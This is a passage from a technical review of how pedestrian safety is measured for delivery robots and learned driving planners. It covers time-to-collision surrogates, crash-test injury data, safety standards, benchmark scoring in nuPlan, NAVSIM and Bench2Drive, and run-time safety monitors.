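PTTC did not predict how comfortable people felt when a robot overtook them from behind. In the group trials, the fitted curves did worse than guessing the average rating, presumably because people can't judge the approach of a robot they haven't seen. Assessors should therefore separate the ratings of people who saw the robot coming from those of people it approached from behind.

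The overtaking results are also less certain. Jafari and Liu's earlier paper, which introduced the measure, seems to describe the same 200 trials, but it reports that pedestrians were clearly more uncomfortable when overtaken than when facing the scooter, while the 2024 article finds no significant difference. The two papers' fitted lines for overtaking differ by almost exactly one point on the discomfort scale, so those ratings were probably coded differently in the two papers. Riders' discomfort tracked PTTC in the earlier paper but not in the 2024 article. The exponential curve for pedestrians facing the scooter is the same in both.

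In further trials with six people, the median PTTC was lower in a lane 1.6 m wide (0.30 s) than in one 1.3 m wide (0.37 s), because riders slowed down in the narrowest lane and sped up in the slightly wider one. Robot tests should therefore cover several lane widths, since the narrowest isn't necessarily the worst.

Nobody has shown that the discomfort curve holds for robots. An e-scooter and a pedestrian closing at 5 m/s with a lateral gap of 1.25 m have a minimum PTTC of 0.5 s. A robot and a pedestrian closing at 2.4 m/s with a lateral gap of 0.6 m have the same minimum PTTC. The curve therefore predicts the same discomfort for both encounters, although the e-scooter is much faster and the robot passes within arm's reach.

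### A robot steered by PTTC

Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, went on to test a real robot. Ten volunteers each walked towards it 20 times along a corridor 3.2 m wide, starting about 30 m away, for 200 trials in all. The robot had a top speed of 2.0 m/s and used four steering rules, five times each per person. All four apply the social force model to the robot, and they differ in how they calculate the push from a pedestrian:

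- *Distance*: the push from a pedestrian grows as they get closer.
- *PTTC*: the push grows as PTTC falls.
- *Distance with look-ahead*: the robot averages the distance-based push over the next 2 s, assuming that both parties keep their velocity.
- *PTTC with look-ahead*: the robot averages the PTTC-based push in the same way.

Steering by PTTC clearly raised the minimum PTTC. The robot reacted earlier and moved more slowly near the pedestrian, but its path had sharper bends. The look-ahead changed little. This isn't surprising for the PTTC rule, because PTTC is already a constant-velocity forecast and the look-ahead reuses the same position and velocity. Jafari and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the rules without look-ahead, so better tuning might produce a larger effect.

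The improvement in minimum PTTC is weak evidence of safety because the rule acts directly on PTTC. In newtons, its push is

$$f = e^{(2.5 - \text{PTTC})/0.2}$$

The push from the pedestrian is 1 N at a PTTC of 2.5 s, 12 N at 2.0 s and 148 N at 1.5 s. At 148 N, this push alone cuts the robot's target speed from 2.0 to 0.7 m/s. A higher minimum PTTC therefore shows mainly that the controller worked as programmed. The robot also calculated the score from the same cameras it steered by, so an error in tracking the pedestrian would affect both the steering and the score.

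A robot can raise its minimum PTTC without leaving anyone more room. In the earlier example, the robot passes with a minimum of 0.67 s. If it stops and lets the pedestrian walk by at the same sideways distance, the minimum rises to 1.14 s, the same as for the lamp post. Stopping would make any contact gentler, but contact speed measures that benefit directly. A fair comparison of steering rules needs at least one measure that none of them controls, preferably from a separate sensor.

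The PTTC rules also made the robot nearly stop just before it reached the pedestrian. This improved the safety score, but some participants took it for hesitation and reported more discomfort, so the robot seemed less safe to them.

The ratings don't show whether steering by PTTC made people more comfortable overall. The median comfort rating was 4 out of 5 for the PTTC rule without look-ahead and 3 for the other three rules, but Jafari and colleagues tested only the effect of adding look-ahead and found no significant differences (p-values from 0.14 to 0.89). Each rule's 50 ratings came from the same ten people, so they contain less information than 50 independent ratings, and the tests could easily have missed a modest effect.

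All ten participants in the trial by Jafari and colleagues were men recruited through a mechanical engineering department, with an average age of 23 and high trust in mobile robots. They met the robot one at a time, with plenty of warning, and the researchers had told them to treat it like a bicycle on a pavement. The trial provides little evidence of how a child, an older person or someone looking at a phone would respond.

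### A robot on a fixed track

Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, studied distracted pedestrians. They drove a robot by remote control along a fixed route through a pedestrian area in Linz, to imitate an automated vehicle that, like a tram, can't steer around people. Ten participants walked back and forth across the route while answering trivia questions on a phone, half the time while also listening to music through headphones. When a participant came close to the route in front of the robot, they received a warning from the robot, the phone or both, or, at random, no warning.

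The experiment produced 224 encounters, 187 of them with complete tracks. The main comparison leaves out cases where people wearing headphones got a warning only from the robot, because they couldn't reliably hear it.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the robot | 84 | 67 |
| Stopped and let it pass | 3 (3%) | 15 (18%) |
| Average PET of those who crossed | 2.97 s | 3.41 s |

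The difference in PET was not significant overall (p = 0.10). It was significant among people wearing headphones (p = 0.01), perhaps because people without headphones could hear the robot's motor anyway. But this was one of several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

PET also excludes everyone who stopped, because it has a value only for people who crossed in front. If the warning stopped the people who would have crossed with the smallest margins, the average PET would rise even if everyone else's margins stayed the same. The share who stopped is therefore an essential part of the result. Each participant experienced both conditions, so personal habits alone can't explain the difference, but 18 stops by ten people are too few to estimate the size of the difference well.

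The PET values again show that road limits fit shared spaces badly. With the 3 s limit that some road studies use, roughly half of the crossings without a warning would count as conflicts.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

Factories take a different approach to robots near people, called speed-and-separation monitoring. The robot measures its distance to the nearest person and slows or stops if that distance becomes too small for its speed. The minimum separation is

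$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed, $t_r$ is the robot's reaction time, $t_s$ is the time it then takes to stop, and $d_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ is an allowance for measurement errors and an outstretched arm.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, a conventional walking speed in machinery safety, and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s and stops in another 0.3 s, covering 0.15 m as it brakes. The allowances add up to 0.3 m.

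| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot while it brakes | | 0.15 |
| Allowances | | 0.30 |
| Minimum separation | | 1.19 |

With the same brakes, the robot needs 0.79 m at 0.5 m/s and 2.22 m at 2.0 m/s.

This calculation also uses a motion model, but a pessimistic one in which the person may turn and walk straight at the robot at any moment. It therefore covers pedestrians who change direction suddenly, whom a constant-velocity model misses. It doesn't cover a child running at 3 m/s, who would require a distance of 1.75 m, or someone who steps out of a doorway 0.5 m away and is too close from the start.

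This safety rule makes the robot stop often. If the robot and the pedestrian are each 0.6 m wide and pass with 0.8 m between their centre lines, the gap between their bodies is only 0.2 m, which is less than the allowances alone. The robot has to stand still until the pedestrian has passed, and on a busy pavement it may hardly move. The freezing robot problem can therefore result from a safety rule as well as from a forecast.

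The method also assumes that a stopped robot is harmless. Some two-legged robots fall over when they lose power, so cutting the power could cause an injury. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that a committee is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance, and aims to publish it around May 2028.

### What the standards leave uncovered

Guidance on speed-and-separation monitoring used to be in ISO/TS 15066, a separate technical specification for robots that work alongside people. According to IBF Solutions, the content of that specification is now part of ISO 10218-2, the revised standard for industrial robot applications. But the scope of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) excludes service robots that the public can access. It also excludes hazards when the public or non-working adults can reach an industrial robot, and the movement of robots mounted on mobile platforms. An assessor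 can use the distance calculation for a pavement robot, but can't claim on that basis that the robot meets ISO 10218-2.

ISO 13482 is the closer match. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots that travel at up to 20 km/h. In *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) argue that the standard is unsuitable for public spaces because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders.

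According to ISO, a revision has reached the approval phase and will replace the 2014 edition. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment extends to service robots in general and has sections on collisions, mental stress and people's awareness of the robot. It sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, so it doesn't specify what a robot should do when crossing a street. It also excludes self-driving cargo transporters covered by the standard IEC 63281-2-2, a category that may include some delivery robots.

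The draft also refers to ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machinery, and warns that the standard's figures may not suit elderly people and children. That warning concerns the robot's intended users, but a child at risk from a pavement robot is more likely to be a passer-by. An assessor should therefore state which ages and approach speeds the calculations cover, even if the robot complies with the relevant standard.

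### How much a contact would hurt

Injury curves for cars don't apply to small robots, so Paez-Granados and Billard ran crash tests at walking and jogging speeds (*Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, 2022). They drove a mobility device into two dummies, one of a small child (1.05 m, 15 kg) and one of an average man. The device weighed 60 kg empty and 133 kg with a passenger.

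| Estimated injury | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, serious head injury (133 kg) | Very low | Very low | 14% |
| Child, serious chest injury (60 kg) | Not significant | Not significant | 32% |
| Child, serious chest injury (133 kg) | Not significant | Not significant | 51% |
| Adult, broken shin bone (133 kg) | 8% | 15% | 33% |

These speeds are those of the robot and the person relative to each other. The highest occurs when a person walking at 1.6 m/s collides head-on with a robot moving at 1.5 m/s. Using a simulation fitted to the tests, Paez-Granados and Billard estimated that a child aged 3 to 12 has a 5% chance of a skull fracture at a relative speed of 1.41 m/s. If the child is walking towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, the robot needs to move at only about 0.3 m/s to produce that speed.

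A soft surface protects a pedestrian's head far more than making the robot lighter does. The severity of a blow to the head depends on the combined mass $m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h)$, where $m_r$ is the robot's mass and $m_h$ the head's. For the child dummy's 2.7 kg head, the combined mass is 2.4 kg with a 20 kg robot and 2.7 kg with a 200 kg one. In the simulation, rubber lowered a standard head injury score by up to 93%.

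A person hit by a robot can be hurt more by the fall than by the impact. The child dummy hit the ground hard enough to cause a serious head injury in 7 of 14 tests and the adult dummy in 1 of 3, and lower speeds did not reliably prevent this. But a dummy can't take a step to keep its balance, so these figures apply only if the person falls. Nobody knows how often a bump at 1.0 m/s would knock over a toddler or a frail adult. The injury rates are also rough, because most combinations of speed and body part were tested only once. Even so, an assessor shouldn't call a contact harmless just because the robot was slow.

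*Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians* outlines a procedure for assessing other robots. The assessor works out which parts of the robot would touch which parts of the body, estimates the injuries, and recommends changes to the design or controls. Height matters a great deal because a hard edge at the level of an adult's shin may hit a child's face.

### Four results to report together

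A robot can behave badly and still score well on any one of these measures, for example on contact speed by staying parked or on progress by hurrying past everybody. The table applies a minimum set of measures to the robot from the earlier example, which passes an oncoming pedestrian with 0.8 m between their centre lines. In the last column, the robot stands still from the moment the pedestrian is 2 m away until they draw level.

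| Result | What to report | Robot keeps going | Robot stops and waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Minimum PTTC | 0.67 s | 1.14 s |
| | Smallest gap between bodies | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Comfort | Ratings, separately for people who did and didn't see the robot coming | Ask people | Ask people |
| Contact severity | Speed of approach, with the part of the body at risk | 2.4 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Progress | Time lost compared with an empty pavement | None | About 1.7 s |

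Stopping improves PTTC and contact severity, but it takes time and leaves the gap unchanged. It could make people more or less comfortable, since some may appreciate the courtesy while others see hesitation, as in the corridor trial.

The most useful benchmark for how closely a robot passes people is a person walking the same route at the same time of day. If 1% of that person's passes have a PTTC below 0.4 s and 10% of the robot's do, the robot is crowding people by local standards. This comparison avoids a threshold borrowed from road traffic and accounts for how narrow and busy the pavement is, as long as the same sensor measures both the person and the robot.

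## Scoring a learned planner before deployment

A learned planner has no written rules for an assessor to check, and a small change in a pedestrian's position can change which path the planner picks. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes a planner that generates 60 candidate paths and ranks them with a small network. The network occasionally chose an unsafe path even though most of the 60 were acceptable.

Knowing what a planner has detected isn't enough to tell how it will drive, either. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that UniAD, a well-known driving network, perceives other road users and predicts their movements well, but its planning part makes little use of this information. Such a planner could detect a pedestrian and still drive as if nobody were there.

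An assessor can calculate surrogate measures from paths alone, and so can compare a neural network, a rule-based planner and a human driver in the same way. But the assessor can't tell from the paths why a car slowed, because slowing for a parked van can look the same as slowing for a pedestrian beside the van.

Test results don't show what the planner would do in kinds of scenes that weren't tested. If it gets through 500 independent scenes without hitting anyone, it would probably hit someone in fewer than 3 in 500 similar scenes, or 0.6%. But if none of the 500 includes a child running out from behind a van, we still don't know how the planner would respond to one.

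### Running the comparison

1. Choose the scenes before running any planner. List the encounters that matter at the intended site, such as people waiting at the kerb or hidden by parked cars, and decide how many scenes of each to include. Picking scenes in which one planner has already failed would bias the comparison against it.
2. Make small variations of each scene. In the crossing example, ten walking speeds and ten starting times give 100 variants. If a planner stops in 97 of them and drives on in three scattered ones, a single run would probably have missed the problem.
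3. Run every planner on every variant. Repeat the runs if the planner or the simulator has a random element.
4. Compute the indicators for every person nearby, using their true positions and not the planner's own detections. Keep the worst value for each person as well as for the scene.
5. Subtract one planner's result from the other's in each scene and average the differences. The standard error of this average is

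$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of independent scenes. The 100 variants of one crossing count as one scene, because they share the same street and the same people.

For *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) had language models write 300,000 driving scenes, ran the scenes in a simulator and labelled the outcomes using measures such as minimum TTC. Nobody knows how often each invented scene occurs on a real street, so the share that ends badly isn't a crash rate. Selecting the scenes with the lowest TTC would also leave out narrow misses, for which TTC is undefined.

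### How nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive score safety

Most developers report results on public benchmarks. In an open-loop test, the planner responds to a recorded scene that its actions can't change, whereas in a closed-loop test its actions affect what happens next.

nuPlan (2023) offers one open-loop mode and two closed-loop modes, in which the other road users either repeat their recorded movements or react. A run lasts up to 15 s, with ten steps a second. According to Luo and colleagues, the closed-loop score combines progress, comfort and minimum TTC, and any collision that is the planner's fault reduces it to zero.

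*NAVSIM* (2024) applies similar scoring to real camera and laser data. The planner sees the scene up to one moment and commits itself to a path for the next four seconds. The program then moves a simulated car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

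The no at-fault collisions score (NC) is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. The drivable area compliance score (DAC) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures the car's progress, and C measures comfort.

*FlowR2A* gives the exact TTC rule. At every 0.1 s step when the planner's car is moving, the program projects the car 1.0 s ahead at constant speed and heading. If any projection produces a collision that would be the car's fault, the TTC term for the whole scene is 0. Otherwise it is 1. The program projects only the planner's car and takes the other positions from the recording.

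This rule treats a TTC of 0.9 s the same as one of 0.1 s, and it uses the same threshold at every speed. An automated car driving at 16 m/s needs 1.6 s to stop, given the reaction time and braking assumed earlier. By contrast, a car that brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and stops 0.8 m short of a standing pedestrian fails the test, because its TTC drops to 0.89 s while it is braking.

Version 2 of NAVSIM adds terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and smoothness, which lowers the weight of TTC from 5/12 to 5/16. It also gives the planner full marks on any term that the human driver also failed in the same scene, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026).

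*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage to version 2. The planner has to continue from positions near where the human driver was after four seconds, using artificial camera images generated for each position. Results count more when the starting position is closer to where the planner's first path ended. The other vehicles react to the planner's car in this version, but *FlowR2A* describes a version 2 score in which everyone else's recorded motion is replayed, so an assessor should check which test produced a published score.

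Bench2Drive tests the planner on 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial graphics. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The score doesn't use TTC, so a planner isn't penalized for passing 5 cm from a pedestrian. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.50. Under one of the two protocols in use, driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70 each time, so two such infractions lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

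| | nuPlan, closed-loop | NAVSIM, version 1 | NAVSIM, version 2 with second stage | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | Up to 15 s | 4 s | Two stages of 4 s | A whole route |
| Other vehicles | Replayed or reacting | Replayed | Reacting | Reacting |
| TTC | Part of the score | Fails within 1.0 s | Fails within 1.0 s | Not used |
| At-fault collision with a road user | Score of 0 | Score of 0 | Score of 0 | Score multiplied by 0.5 or 0.6 |

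The choice of scenes limits what a NAVSIM score can show about danger. To remove data errors, NAVSIM excludes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8. A driver who fails the TTC test can score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so the standard test set contains no scene in which the human driver came within a second of an at-fault collision. This selection produces the human TTC score of 100%, so an assessor can't use that score as a baseline for human safety.

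On this test set, a car that keeps its speed and heading scores 20.6, the human drivers score 94.8 and *FlowR2A* scores 92.8. *FlowR2A*'s collision term is 98.8%, so it was at fault in a collision in at least 1.2% of about 12,000 scenes, or roughly 145. That total doesn't separate out collisions with pedestrians, so an assessor would have to count those.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues re-ran eight planners on Bench2Drive. TFv6, the best planner that relied on its own sensors, scored 94.5 and completed 86% of the routes without an infraction. A rule-based planner given every road user's true position scored 96.6.

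### How well open-loop and closed-loop results agree

An open-loop test starts each scene from where a human driver left the car, so errors don't carry over from one scene to the next. A planner that drifts sideways at 5 cm/s is 0.2 m off after a four-second test, but without correction it would be a metre off after 20 s. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests can't measure this accumulation, or whether a planner can recover from it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that these tests often penalise a planner for choosing a valid alternative to what the human did.

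Wang and colleagues compared published open-loop results with Bench2Drive driving scores. For seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the human one had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With so few planners, this is indistinguishable from no relationship. NAVSIM scores did much better on a set of eight planners:

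| NAVSIM result | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Total score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| TTC | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

The total score's correlation with the driving score has a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.98. For TTC, the interval is about −0.2 to 0.9, so we can't conclude from eight planners that TTC is related to the driving score. The planners are also hard to rank by TTC because their results all fell between 92.9% and 97.2%.

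Progress predicts the driving score best, as expected, because the score mostly rewards finishing the route. These figures therefore don't show that TTC is a poor safety measure. Testing whether TTC predicts closed-loop collisions would require a count of those collisions, preferably with pedestrian collisions listed separately.

The planner SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for collisions, drivable area and TTC, but only the fifth-best driving score of the eight planners. Wang and colleagues think its caution lowered that score through penalties for slow driving. They may be wrong, because they also say that the protocol behind these driving scores reports slow driving separately.

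Cao and colleagues compared their two-stage test with closed-loop runs in nuPlan, using a larger sample of 83 planners. The two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, and a single-stage score explained 70%. But the open-loop and closed-loop scores use similar formulas, which increases the agreement between them. The planners also received everyone's true position, so the comparison can't show whether the scores agree for a planner that fails to detect pedestrians.

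Closed-loop tests also have faults. Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes overrides the planner's steering and steers towards the next point on the route. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of one network, UniAD, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of another, VAD, stayed at about 52. They also tested a car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route. It scored 48.6 under the standard protocol. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same planner's score can vary by about five points between runs, so standard scores on this subset barely distinguish two well-known networks from a car that ignores its sensors.

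The correction also reverses the ranking of UniAD and VAD. In the published results that Wang and colleagues collected, UniAD scored 45.8 on the full benchmark and VAD scored 42.4. After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the steering and the spacing of the route points, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD scored 46.2.

An assessor should run one test based on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other agents react to the planner, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends. If the tests rank two planners differently, the assessor should examine the scenes responsible rather than average the scores, which would hide the disagreement.

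### Simulated people who can't react or always yield

In Cao and colleagues' test, the other vehicles react to the planner's car, but pedestrians repeat their recorded movements. This can make the planner's score too high or too low, depending on what the recorded driver did.

Suppose that in one recording of the crossing example, the driver stopped and the pedestrian walked across. If a planner keeps going at 8 m/s, the replayed pedestrian walks in front of it and the test records a collision, although a real pedestrian might have waited. In another recording, the driver kept going and the pedestrian waited at the kerb. A planner that also keeps going gets a full score, while one that stops makes less progress because it waits for a pedestrian who never crosses.

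Simulated pedestrians who always yield cause a worse problem, because they can make a dangerous planner score higher than a careful one. Suppose one planner slows for everyone at the kerb and another never slows. If every pedestrian yields, neither planner hits anyone, and the one that never slows scores higher because it makes more progress. If ten in 100 real pedestrians would walk out regardless, that planner would hit those ten. As with forecasts that depend on the plan, an assessor should therefore run the same scenes with pedestrians who yield, with pedestrians who don't, and with a mixture of the two based on local recordings.

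In Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' robot simulation, the pedestrians were replayed from recordings and couldn't step aside as real ones would, so the replay may have caused some of the collisions. A replayed pedestrian can also walk straight into a robot that has stopped to wait. Scores for a learned navigation policy tested this way should list contacts with a stationary robot separately, because otherwise the policy that waits most often may appear to be the most dangerous.

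### FutureRisk and the ranking of four planners

A planner that leaves people plenty of room and one that barely misses a pedestrian can have the same collision rate. To tell them apart, Luo and colleagues designed FutureRisk (October 2026), which scores a path by how close it came to danger and for how long.

For each other road user, the calculation starts from a required safety time, which is a reaction time plus the closing speed divided by the available braking, with an allowance for uncertainty. A neural network can adjust the median of this time by up to a factor of two. It also estimates how soon a critical event would occur, meaning a collision or an unusually hard evasive manoeuvre. The risk $R_j$ from road user $j$ is roughly the probability that the event comes within the required safety time, with a further learned correction. The total is

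$$R = 1 - \prod_j (1 - R_j)$$

Five people with a risk of 0.1 each give a combined risk of 0.41, so a busy scene scores higher than a quiet one even if nobody in it is in particular danger. Luo and colleagues therefore compare paths only in scenes with the same surrounding road users.

FutureRisk scored an AUROC of 0.793 on the simulated crashes in DeepAccident, compared with 0.685 for the best TTC measure and 0.529 for a rule based on a fixed formula for safe distance. But FutureRisk uses the movements that actually followed, including any contact, so its score doesn't measure how well it would warn of a collision.

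FutureRisk's advantage is less clear for collision-free paths, which it is mainly meant to score. Its rank correlation with the hardest evasive manoeuvre in each scene was 0.276, about the same as the best TTC measure's (0.274) and lower than the safe-distance rule's (0.363). Luo and colleagues also took one collision and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. A TTC score jumped from its maximum to zero between two positions 2 cm apart. FutureRisk changed gradually, but by no more than 0.19 in total, which is a small difference between a crash and 6 m of clearance.

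They then scored four planners on clips of one type of accident scene from Bench2Drive, using 13 clips for one planner and 15 for each of the others. The other road users' movements stayed fixed. The two safest planners were the same by FutureRisk and by collision rate, but UniAD had a lower average risk than VAD, 0.382 against 0.423, while VAD had a lower collision rate.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gap in average risk almost entirely to one clip. In that clip, UniAD collided after 0.6 s and scored 0.962. VAD did not collide within the four-second window but ended up 3.4 m from another road user, closing at about 4 m/s, and scored 0.975. Without the clip, VAD's average falls to 0.383, nearly matching UniAD's 0.382.

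But this comparison removes the clip only from VAD's average. Removing it from both lowers UniAD's average to about 0.341 and makes the gap as large as before, because the two planners scored almost the same in that clip. The clip matters more for the collision rate, which counts UniAD's contact but not VAD's close approach. Detecting that approach also didn't require a learned score, since dividing 3.4 m by 4 m/s gives a PTTC of 0.85 s.

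Fifteen clips are too few to rank the planners reliably by either measure. One collision changes the collision rate by 6.7 percentage points, and a difference between two planners in only one clip could easily be due to chance. A simple sign test would reach significance at the 5% level only if the two planners differed in at least six clips, all in favour of the same planner.

Suppose the difference in average risk between the planners has a standard deviation of 0.3 across clips. With 15 clips, the standard error is then 0.08, twice the observed gap of 0.041. Reducing the standard error to half the gap would take about 210 clips. Before the main test, an assessor can estimate the standard deviation from a small trial and calculate how many clips are needed.

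### When the planner has trained on the measure

Developers can train a planner on the same scores later used to evaluate it. Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 NAVSIM competition, extended the TransFuser network by learning to predict NAVSIM's subscores for many candidate paths. It scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser. For *FlowR2A*, the developers ran 8,192 candidate paths through NAVSIM's scoring program for each of about 103,000 training scenes and trained the planner on the results. Cheng and colleagues cite Hydra-MDP and several later planners as evidence that TTC now affects training as well as testing.

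Some of the improvement may be real, since learning to avoid collisions in NAVSIM probably helps a planner avoid them elsewhere. But a planner trained this way also learns the scoring program's errors. *FlowR2A* reports that gaps between areas on NAVSIM's maps sometimes cause the program to wrongly record that a car has left the road, and these false results entered the training data.

The planner can also learn to trade safety for points. *FlowR2A* lets its user request paths with a particular total score:

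| Requested score | Scenes failing the TTC test | Progress | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.6% | 75.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.95 | 4.4% | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| 1.00 | 7.4% | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Raising the request from 0.90 to 1.00 doubles the number of scenes that fail the time-to-collision (TTC) test, but the total score still rises because the car makes more progress. An assessor who looked only at the total score would therefore prefer the riskier setting.

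SafeDrive may be another case. It has components aimed at NAVSIM's collision and drivable-area subscores, and it led the eight planners on both but did much worse in closed-loop driving. However, DriveSuprim, which Cheng and colleagues also list among the planners shaped by TTC, had the highest NAVSIM total and the second-highest driving score. Training on a measure evidently doesn't always worsen a planner's results elsewhere, and these planners differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of that training.

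A plot of the minimum TTC in each encounter can show that a planner has been trained to a threshold. If many encounters have a minimum between 1.0 and 1.1 s and hardly any have one between 0.9 and 1.0 s, the planner has probably learned to stay just above NAVSIM's 1.0 s limit.

The remedy is to hold back a measure that the developers haven't used in training and that measures something different. Another version of TTC would reward much the same behaviour. Required deceleration is a better choice because it can differ widely between cases with the same TTC. At a TTC of 1.05 s, a car approaching a standing pedestrian needs 3.8 m/s² of braking if it is travelling at 8 m/s, and 7.6 m/s² at 16 m/s. Both cases pass NAVSIM's test, but the second needs an emergency stop. Evasive acceleration is another candidate, but it is zero for narrow misses, so it should be used together with the smallest gap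 between bodies. The assessor should also hold back some scenes and at least one way of simulating pedestrians.

A held-back measure loses its value if developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions. Three copies of TransFuser that differed only in their training seed had NAVSIM scores with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. The best of 20 such copies would score about one point above average by chance, without being any safer. The assessor should therefore apply the held-back measure only to the version the developer intends to deploy, and use new scenes if that version fails and the developer submits another.

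## Checking a learned planner's decisions while it drives

Tests before deployment cover only the kinds of scene that somebody thought to include. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that published evidence for the safety of learned planners consists mostly of benchmark results, and that practical systems will probably need a further check on the road. One such check is a run-time monitor, a separate component that tests each planned path during operation and can replace it, usually with braking.

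Here, surrogate measures trigger an action, which is the third use described at the start. Salah and colleagues note that most researchers still calculate them afterwards, while a smaller group feeds them into the vehicle's controls as it drives.

### Planner, monitor and fallback

The arrangement descends from the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a high-performance controller paired with a verified, simpler one that takes over when safety is threatened. With a learned planner, the cycle runs like this:

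1. The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The monitor works out where nearby people could be at each moment and tests whether the path stays clear of them.
3. If the path passes, the vehicle follows the first fraction of a second of it, and the cycle starts again.
4. If the path fails, a fallback such as braking takes over.

The monitor checks only the path, so it needs no access to the neural network. It can also be fast. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a learned cruise-control system and measured about 2 ms per step for the planner and filter together on an ordinary processor.

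Deciding when to intervene is difficult. A car at 8 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 8 m to stop, so a monitor that waits until the car is 5 m from a pedestrian can only reduce the impact speed. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback would still work after the next step. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that tracks the stopping margin, which is the room that would be left if the car started braking now. When the margin gets too small, the filter mixes braking into the planner's command.

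*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists other monitors, including some that detect unfamiliar inputs and some that try to predict failures from the network's internal activity. These can show that a planner is in a situation it isn't equipped to handle, but a planner can also choose a bad path in a familiar scene.

The fallback can also be unsafe. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that brakes when no path passes its check, but the braking itself doesn't have to pass. The cruise-control study found that emergency braking could violate the constraint it was supposed to protect. A vehicle that stops all the time is useless, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends that developers report how often the fallback takes over as well as how often the robot collides. The fallback in that paper has four stages: stop, back up to the last position with an acceptable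 option, search again for a path, and call a human operator.

Everything else depends on step 2, and there are three main ways to define where people could be.

### Fixed assumptions: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The simplest way is to write down limits on how road users behave and calculate a safe distance from them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, do this in a set of rules they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Their safe distance behind another road user is

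$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

and it is zero if this comes out negative. The car's speed is $v$, its reaction time is $\rho$, $a$ is the most it might accelerate while reacting, and $b$ is the least it will brake afterwards. The road user in front moves at $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_f$.

For a stationary obstacle, the last term disappears. Suppose a car travels at 8 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 s, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 4.25 m while reacting and 10.1 m while braking, so it needs 14.4 m. The 19.7 m in the crossing example is enough. If the car keeps its speed, the distance falls to 14.4 m after 0.67 s, and the car then has to respond.

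The second car in that example has the same TTC but fails, because it is 39.4 m away and, at 16 m/s, needs 44.4 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds this way never runs into the one in front, provided the one in front stays within the assumed limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the result for movement along the lane. The cars can still collide if these assumptions fail, for example if the car in front brakes harder than $b_f$, or if the road is icy and the car behind can't brake as hard as $b$.

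Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving would become impossible if a car assumed the worst, because it would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly. They want regulators to choose reasonable values for these assumptions.

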